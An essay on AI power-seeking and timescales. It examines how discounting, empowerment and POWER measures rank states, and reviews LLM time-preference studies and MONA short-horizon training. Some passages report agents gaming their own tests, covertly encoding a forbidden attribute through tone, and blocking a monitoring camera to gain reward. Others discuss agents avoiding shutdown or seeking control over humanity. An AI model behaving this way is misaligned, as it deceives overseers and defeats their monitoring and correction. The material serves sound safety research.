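METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has a well-known measure called the "time horizon", which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, judged by how long the task takes a skilled person. It measures ability, not how much the model values an outcome a day or a year away, so it doesn't show whether training has given the model a timescale. A model could complete a programming task that takes a person a whole day while giving no weight to anything that happens after it hands in the code, and a very patient agent could fail at tasks that take a person ten minutes.

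Studies of language-model agents' empowerment don't show the agents' own timescale either, because the researchers choose one. Song and colleagues, for example, chose the γ that set how far ahead they measured an agent's influence. They compared the result with a discounted task score, and discounting the score can itself change which model looks better. The table shows two of their four types of web task.

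| Task and model | Success rate | Average steps in successful runs | Discounted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop administration, GPT-4o | 14.8% | 15.2 | 0.069 |
| Shop administration, o3 | 17.0% | 20.9 | 0.060 |
| Reddit, GPT-4o | 14.2% | 13.6 | 0.054 |
| Reddit, o3 | 17.1% | 19.7 | 0.032 |

OpenAI's o3 succeeded more often than GPT-4o on both types of task but took longer, so its discounted score was lower. The discount was part of the scoring, so this result doesn't show that o3 is more patient than GPT-4o.

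### Choosing between money now and money later

A more direct test is to have a model choose between money now and money later. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), models chose between $1,000 now and sums from $500 to $30,000 after delays of 1 to 60 months. GPT-4o's choices closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, in which a reward after a delay of t is worth 1/(1 + kt) times as much as the same reward now. Among the models tested, hyperbolic curves fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones.

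Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, found discount rates (k) below 0.005 for language models, compared with about 0.013 for people. If time is measured in days, $100 received in 100 days is worth at least $67 today at the models' rate and about $43 at the human rate.

A hyperbolic curve doesn't correspond to any single γ. At k = 0.013, the discount factor for one more day of waiting is 0.987 at first and 0.998 after a year. Hyperbolic discounting is also time-inconsistent, so an agent could plan to gain control later and then abandon the plan.

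It's also unclear whether these curves describe a stable preference. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues had models reason before answering, a 4-billion-parameter model became less patient and an 8-billion-parameter model became more patient. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that most of the models it covers, including several reasoning models, did not show the expected pattern of choosing the later sum more often when it was larger or the delay was shorter.

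Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models take account of a deadline. Their 960 prompts offered $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum, up to $500,000, in ten years. When the deadline was between one and five years away, only the smaller sum could arrive in time. The 4-billion-parameter model chose the larger sum about half the time, mostly because of the order of the options. Of the 30 models tested, only leading commercial ones, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose correctly at least 95% of the time. The failures look more like reasoning errors than a preference for waiting, so a discount rate fitted to a weak model's answers may partly reflect those errors.

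A model's apparent timescale is also easy to change without retraining. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini chose later rewards when the prompt encouraged them to think about the future. Rios-Sialer and colleagues directly changed the 4-billion-parameter model's internal activity, which more than tripled the odds of a long-term answer relative to a short-term one.

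Choices in a longer task might be better evidence than answers to a questionnaire. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2025), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, had models play a job seeker who can accept a wage offer or wait for a better one. The offers a model rejects imply a discount factor, but some models' choices did not fit any consistent set of preferences.

In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) tried to separate discounting from search depth. They studied three open-weight models in games about sharing money and resources that lasted one to five rounds. Their statistical model has one parameter for how much a player discounts later rounds and another for how often it considers only the current round. The two parameters are hard to tell apart in such short games, because a player that considers only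 the current round makes the same choices as one with a discount factor of 0.

Their main findings concern other preferences, but they give a reason to be cautious about questionnaires. In one-off choices, the language models valued their own and their partner's money about equally. In the games, they gave almost no weight to their partner's money, even in the last round, when they had no later rounds to plan for. Choices in one game did help predict choices in another. If preferences about time also differ between one-off choices and games, a model's answers about money now or later may be a poor guide to how it would act as an agent.

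### Training with a deliberately short horizon

Other research tries to set an agent's timescale through training. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose training an agent at γ = 0, so that each action earns credit only for its immediate reward. To keep the agent useful, an overseer adds an approval score for how much the action seems likely to help later. The score must not depend on what actually happens later. The agent can then learn to take useful early steps, but it gains nothing from a long-term strategy that the overseer doesn't recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues prove that such an agent has no incentive to control states after the current one, whereas ordinary training gives it an incentive to control all of them.

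In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests so simple that bad code could pass. Under MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate, thorough set. In another experiment, the model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the summary alone. It learned to hint at the nationality through the summary's tone under ordinary training, but not under MONA.

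Both tasks had only two steps, so Farquhar and colleagues used a gridworld to compare a range of horizons. The agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole, and a camera ended the episode once it saw a box go in. With a short horizon, the agent pushed in one box, as intended. With a longer one, it first blocked the camera and then pushed in both. When the approval scores were noisy, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task well. This is the clearest case of a training horizon changing whether an agent interferes with its environment to gain more later. But the researchers calculated the best policy for each horizon directly, so the experiment doesn't show what timescale a neural network would learn.

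Setting γ to 0 doesn't guarantee a short-sighted agent. In a variant of the loan experiment, the approval score came from letting a frozen copy of the model finish the task and checking the result. The trained model again learned to hint at nationality, because its immediate reward now depended on a later outcome. Farquhar and colleagues also note that this kind of training only removes an incentive, so an agent might still pursue long-term plans for other reasons, just as a language model trained to predict the next word can write a coherent paragraph.

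These experiments test agents on the kind of task they trained on. None of the studies in this section trains otherwise identical agents with different discount factors or episode lengths and then measures, in a new environment, how much control the agents would give up now to have more later. Without such evidence, we cannot infer the timescale on which a trained agent would seek control from its training γ alone.

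## Whether "maximise control" is a definite goal before a timescale is chosen

If training doesn't settle an agent's timescale, the goal itself might. On this view, an AI that wants as much control as possible already has a complete goal, and nobody needs to add a discount factor. A sceptic can argue as follows:

1. A control measure gives no scores until someone sets its timescale.
2. Two timescales can rank the same two states in opposite orders.
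3. Nothing in the idea of control favours one timescale over the others.
4. "Maximise control" is therefore a family of goals, one for each timescale.

The choice of timescale matters because it can reverse the rankings, whereas switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit never changes which of two days is warmer. Empowerment ranks the Hall and the Corridor in one order at n = 1 and in the opposite order at n = 2. The argument therefore depends on whether anything in the idea of control, or in the agent's situation, gives a reason to choose a particular timescale.

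### Comparisons that hold at every timescale

One response is to use only the comparisons on which all timescales agree. State A then counts as having at least as much control as state B if A's score is at least as high as B's for every horizon n, or for every discount factor γ. This ranking is a partial order, so it never ranks states in a circle but can leave some pairs unranked.

Economists use the same idea when people disagree about how much to discount the future, as in debates over climate policy. *On Multiple Discount Rates* (Chambers and Echenique, 2018) compares several ways to resolve such disagreements. In one of them, the Pareto model, one stream of benefits is better than another only if its discounted value is higher at every discount factor in a given set. *Multidimensional Risk Made Easy* (2026) extends the test to uncertain benefits, where the comparison must also hold at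 every level of sensitivity to risk. Each added requirement can leave more pairs of streams unranked.

The table applies the test to n-step empowerment, in bits. It includes a second hall, which leads to four rooms.

| Place | n = 1 | n = 2 to 10 | n = 11 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead-end room | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten-step corridor | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Corridor | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Hall | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
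| Four-room hall | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The partial order ranks six of the ten pairs. The dead-end room never scores above any of the others, the Corridor is never behind the ten-step corridor, and the four-room hall is always ahead of the Hall. In each of the other four pairs, a hall leads at n = 1 and a corridor overtakes it later, so the order does not rank them. POWER with uniform rewards ranks the same six pairs.

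At every timescale, therefore, no state gives less control than a dead end, such as being switched off. (For POWER, this requires a reward prior that doesn't favour the dead end.) But at some timescales, other states give no more control than a dead end. At n = 1 the Corridor scores 0 bits, the same as a dead end, and its POWER falls to a dead end's 0.5 as γ approaches 0. An agent with such a short timescale has no reason to prefer the Corridor to being switched off. The order also compares states, not plans. With n = 1, the greedy agent at the Depot moved to the Hub, although every move from there leads to a dead end.

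Using a discount factor instead of a fixed number of steps can rank more pairs. For example, n-step empowerment can't rank the hub with three side rooms against one of those rooms, because which of them scores higher alternates as n grows. Discounted empowerment is higher at the hub for every γ between 0 and 1, because the agent gets its choice one step sooner there. The Hall and the Corridor stay unranked either way, so an agent at Start that accepted only comparisons that hold for every n or every γ would have no basis for choosing between them.

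### Setting the timescale to infinity

A defender could say that "as much control as possible" means control over the whole future, which suggests setting γ to 1. In a finite world with a given reward prior, POWER then has a definite value in every state, and the Corridor scores 0.89 to the Hall's 0.75. But n-step empowerment may not settle on a value as n grows, because it can alternate forever between odd and even n. On both measures, many states also have equal scores in the long run because each can reach the others.

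Turner and colleagues note that optimal policies ignore temporary reward when γ = 1, so a ten-step corridor and a million-step corridor have the same POWER if they lead to the same rooms.

At γ = 1, POWER ignores temporary reward, so it can fail to distinguish between rooms when the agent can't stay in any of them forever. Suppose that in every room, the agent has a 1% chance at each step of breaking down and entering a single permanent "off" state. The Hall and the Corridor then both have a POWER of 0.5 at γ = 1, the same as the off state, because the agent is certain to end up there eventually. At γ = 0.99, the Hall has a POWER of 0.63 and the Corridor 0.69.

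A better version ranks one state above another if the first has higher POWER at every γ close enough to 1. With uniform rewards, this ranks all the states in any finite world, though some may tie exactly. It ranks the Corridor above the Hall even when the rooms can break down, and it ranks a short corridor above a long one that leads to the same rooms.

This goal is definite but extreme, and few people who speak of an AI seeking control have it in mind. Suppose a million-step corridor leads to four rooms. The corridor ranks above the Hall because its POWER is higher once the effective horizon exceeds about 5.5 million steps. An agent with this goal would therefore go a million steps without any choice to gain one more room than the Hall offers.

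It is also unclear why "control" should mean control over the longest timescales. The limit as γ approaches 0 is equally free of arbitrary numbers, and it ranks the Hall above the Corridor. Neither measure implies that "as much as possible" means control over the whole future, though a defender can say that this is the more natural reading of the phrase.

An agent whose reward at each step is its control could maximise the long-run average of that reward, known as the Cesàro average, which needs no discount factor. However, *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions* (2025) points out that some bounded streams have no such average. For example, an agent might have 1 bit of control for one step, 0 bits for two steps, 1 bit for four and 0 for eight, with each stretch twice as long as the one before. Its running average would swing between about one-third and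 two-thirds forever. This can't happen to an agent that follows a fixed policy in a finite world, but it can if the agent's policy changes over time.

### Averaging over timescales

Another option is to add up empowerment over many horizons, which *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* presents as a way to avoid choosing one for each environment. But the sum still depends on a discount, λ, and a longest horizon, H. Even with no discounting (λ = 1), the Hall has the higher total if H is 2, and the Corridor does if H is 3. The ten-step corridor has a higher total than the Hall only if H is at least 22.

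Giving every timescale equal weight doesn't avoid the choice, because "equal" depends on how we describe the timescale. The table compares giving equal weight to all values of γ from 0 to 1 with giving equal weight to each whole-number effective horizon from 1 to 100 steps.

| Equal weight on | POWER: Hall | POWER: Corridor | Discounted empowerment: Hall | Discounted empowerment: Corridor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
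| Every γ from 0 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.79 bits | 1.00 bits |
| Every effective horizon from 1 to 100 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 1.50 bits | 2.74 bits |

The Hall ranks first on POWER when all values of γ are weighted equally, but the Corridor ranks first when all effective horizons are weighted equally. Weighting γ equally strongly favours the short term, because half of all values of γ correspond to an effective horizon of less than two steps.

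The ranking also depends on whether the agent measures control in bits or in reachable states. If it gives equal weight to n = 1 and n = 2, the Hall averages 1.58 bits and the Corridor 1.5 bits, but the Hall averages 3 reachable states and the Corridor 4.5.

An agent could also judge each state by its lowest POWER across values of γ, a rule that Chambers and Echenique call maxmin. Over all values of γ, the Hall's lowest POWER is 0.75 and the Corridor's is 0.5, so the Hall ranks higher. If the agent considers only values of γ from 0.7 up, the Corridor's lowest POWER is 0.77 and the Corridor ranks higher. Chambers and Echenique show that different axioms about fairness between generations lead to different rules, including averaging and maxmin, so someone still has to decide which axioms to accept.

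Averaging over accumulation discounts can also make an agent abandon its plans. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, describes an agent that values both work and play. Each step of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, and each step of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two gives these totals:

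| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The agent plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. Tomorrow it faces the same choice and plays again, so it ends up always playing, the worst of the four plans. Pitis proves that when objectives can have any discount factors, no way of combining them produces an agent that has consistent preferences under risk, keeps to its plans, takes account of every objective, and is indifferent between options that are equally good under every objective. Such an agent would need the same discount factor as each objective, which is impossible if they differ. Pitis avoids this by letting rewards depend on what the agent has already done, which requires one extra parameter for each objective.

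Averaging over measurement horizons doesn't cause this inconsistency, because each state still gets one fixed score and the agent can add up those scores with a single γ. However, the average requires a weight for each horizon.

Treating the weights as probabilities would help only if there were a correct timescale to be uncertain about. An assistant can be unsure which timescale its user has in mind and ask, and an agent can be unsure how long it will survive and learn from experience. But an agent that wants control for its own sake has no similar fact to discover that would tell it which timescale to use.

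### Whether other goals have the same problem

The sceptic's argument may seem to apply to almost any goal, because almost any goal involves trade-offs over time. An AI that wants paperclips has to decide whether a thousand now are better than two thousand next year. If "maximise paperclips" is still meaningful without a timescale, perhaps "maximise control" is too.

This reply is fair for the accumulation discount, since setting a date for the goal removes the need for one. But control also needs a measurement horizon, which a count of paperclips doesn't. "Have as many paperclips as possible at step 10" is a definite goal, because anyone can count the paperclips at that step. The goal "have as much control as possible at step 10" is still indefinite, because an agent that could be in either the Hall or the Corridor at that step wouldn't know which was better without a measurement horizon.

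Some goals don't need a discount factor. An agent may care only about the final outcome, such as whether it wins a chess game. If it seeks control as a means to such a goal, the goal can determine how far ahead to measure control.

For example, Ji and colleagues ask where an agent should go if it will soon receive an unknown task. Suppose the task will be to occupy one of the eleven rooms, chosen at random, by a deadline. With one step, the agent succeeds 3 times out of 11 from the Hall and never from the Corridor. With two steps, it still succeeds 3 times out of 11 from the Hall, but 8 times out of 11 from the Corridor. The deadline determines which place gives the agent more useful control. Turner's model of an agent waiting to learn its reward function fixes the timescale in a similar way.

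A purpose doesn't always determine the timescale. "Help people" leaves open whether to help them this year or over the next century. But people can at least ask what the help is for and whom it should benefit, whereas control with no further purpose gives them no similar basis for choosing a timescale.

A designer can specify "maximise POWER at γ = 0.99 under this reward prior", which is a definite goal. The Crafter agent also had a definite goal because its developers set both discounts to 0.95. The sceptic's argument applies only to "maximise control" without such qualifications.

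### Control also depends on what the agent wants

Even a fixed timescale would not always settle which position gives more control. Tarsney studies power without discounting in decision trees, where choices and chance events lead to final outcomes. Each strategy gives the agent a lottery, meaning a probability for each outcome. On Tarsney's simplest definition, one position gives at least as much power as another if it offers every lottery the other does.

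An agent with randomly generated goals is then more likely to choose the position that offers strictly more lotteries. This supports the idea that most agents would rather survive, because an agent that survives can usually do nothing and get the same lottery as one that doesn't survive, and it can also choose other lotteries.

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so this definition seldom ranks them. A broader definition lets us relabel outcomes before comparing them. It ranks the Corridor above the Hall without any timescale, because the Corridor's eight rooms contain a relabelled copy of the Hall's three. This works only because the definition ignores how soon the agent reaches each room. If we know that the agent prefers to arrive sooner, its goals no longer treat all outcomes alike, and Tarsney's results don't apply.

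Tarsney also proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one agents with unknown goals will tend to choose. The proof compares two positions, illustrated here with ten possible outcomes. In the first, the agent can rule out any single outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any single outcome to 3/12, leaving the rest at 1/12 each. The table gives the expected value for two kinds of agent, with good outcomes worth 1 and bad ones worth 0.

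| Agent | Can rule out one outcome | Can favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (nine good outcomes, one bad) | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please (one good outcome, nine bad) | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The easy-to-please agent prefers protection against the one bad outcome, while the hard-to-please agent prefers a better chance of the one good outcome. Both positions take the same time, so discounting can't determine which is better. The reward prior affects POWER in a similar way, since the Corridor's POWER overtakes the Hall's at a much lower γ when good rooms are rare.

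### Agents close to absolute power

The disagreements matter less at very high levels of power. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent that maximises expected value would not prefer any other position, whatever its goals, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is more predictive for AI agents with a good chance of gaining such power than for agents in a world like today's, where even the most powerful individuals face rivals and seeking power is risky.

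The answer in this case is also the same at every timescale if the agent already has the power. If it can move to any state in one step and stay there, its POWER is as high as possible at every γ.

Agents that maximise control over different timescales can disagree about whether to work towards control that comes later. Suppose an agent must go through ten steps with no choice before it can reach any state it likes. With uniform rewards, its POWER is at most 1/2 + γ¹⁰/2. The Hall, with its three rooms, has higher POWER unless γ is above about 0.93, an effective horizon of about 15 steps. An impatient agent could therefore prefer a small choice now to almost unlimited control later.

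### How the description of the world changes the answer

Control scores also depend on how the modeller divides the world into states. Thorstad takes one of Turner and colleagues' environments, in which an agent can enter one of two rooms or a single shutdown state, and replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of states that the agent can move around freely but never leave. Each state could be a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that entering it is optimal for at least as many reward functions as entering either room, at every γ.

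Thorstad argues that this leaves defenders of the theorems with a dilemma. If agents would choose Dreamland, developers could keep them harmless by offering it. If a sophisticated agent would see Dreamland as little different from being switched off, then counting states is a poor way to predict whether agents would avoid shutdown.

The same change can remove the ranking reversal between the Hall and the Corridor. Suppose we describe one of the Hall's rooms as ten separate spots. The agent enters at one of them and can then stay there or move to any other. The Hall's empowerment is still 1.58 bits at n = 1 but rises to 3.58 bits from n = 2, so it is always higher than the Corridor's, which is 0 at n = 1 and 3 from n = 2. If each spot has its own uniform reward, the Hall's POWER is also higher at every γ. Describing all eleven rooms this way brings the reversal back, with the Corridor taking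 the lead at n = 3 instead of n = 2.

A reader of the POWER paper proposed a more extreme case in a forum debate. Suppose every state includes a record of all the agent's past actions, and the agent has the same number of actions in every state. Different histories then lead to different states, and the world becomes a tree that branches the same way at every state. If rewards are independent draws from one distribution, POWER is the same in every state for any given γ, even in states that were dead ends before the record was added. If the agent can sense the record, its n-step empowerment is also the same in every state.

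Turner accepted the mathematics but pointed out that the new description changes the reward prior, because most of the goals it covers concern the record of the agent's actions. If we keep the original goals, which depend only on the rest of the world, the original tendencies, such as avoiding shutdown, return. Turner also found the record unnatural because, unlike a security camera, it would keep logging the agent's actions even after the agent was destroyed. The reader replied that a detailed physical world might contain such a record anyway, because in a deterministic and reversible world the present state generally reveals the past.

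Turner's point about goals seems the stronger one, since few useful goals depend on a complete log of past actions. But it means we can't compare how much control two states offer without some idea of which differences between outcomes matter. An agent that wants only control has no other goal to determine which differences those are.

### What theorems about power can establish

The theorems also don't show that an agent with a reason to gain power would seek it by any means. Most people would find more money useful, for example, but few would rob a bank to get it. Thorstad distinguishes three claims, each harder to establish than the one before: that power helps agents achieve many different goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that many will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

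Thorstad argues that Turner and colleagues' theorems don't establish the last claim. The theorems suggest that agents with many kinds of goal would avoid shutdown, which is different from trying to disempower people. An agent could also seek POWER to help humanity.

Another objection concerns the meaning of "most" goals. Suppose an agent can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and it values only helping. If we rearrange the values it gives these actions, a crime has the highest value in 18 of the 24 possible orders. Thorstad argues that we can infer little from this about what the agent will do, because its values were shaped by upbringing or training rather than assigned at random.

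How reassuring this is depends on how training affects an agent's motives. Thorstad (2024) distinguishes understanding that an action is wrong from being motivated to avoid it in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. Thorstad cites evidence that current AI systems can reproduce many human moral judgments, which bears on understanding. On motivation, Thorstad says only that anyone who expects superintelligent agents to ignore moral reasons must argue for that claim.

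The bank example doesn't apply to an AI whose only goal is control, because such an AI would have no scruples. But its goal doesn't specify a timescale, so we can't predict whether it would accept years of weakness to gain a stronger position later or take whatever control it could get soonest.
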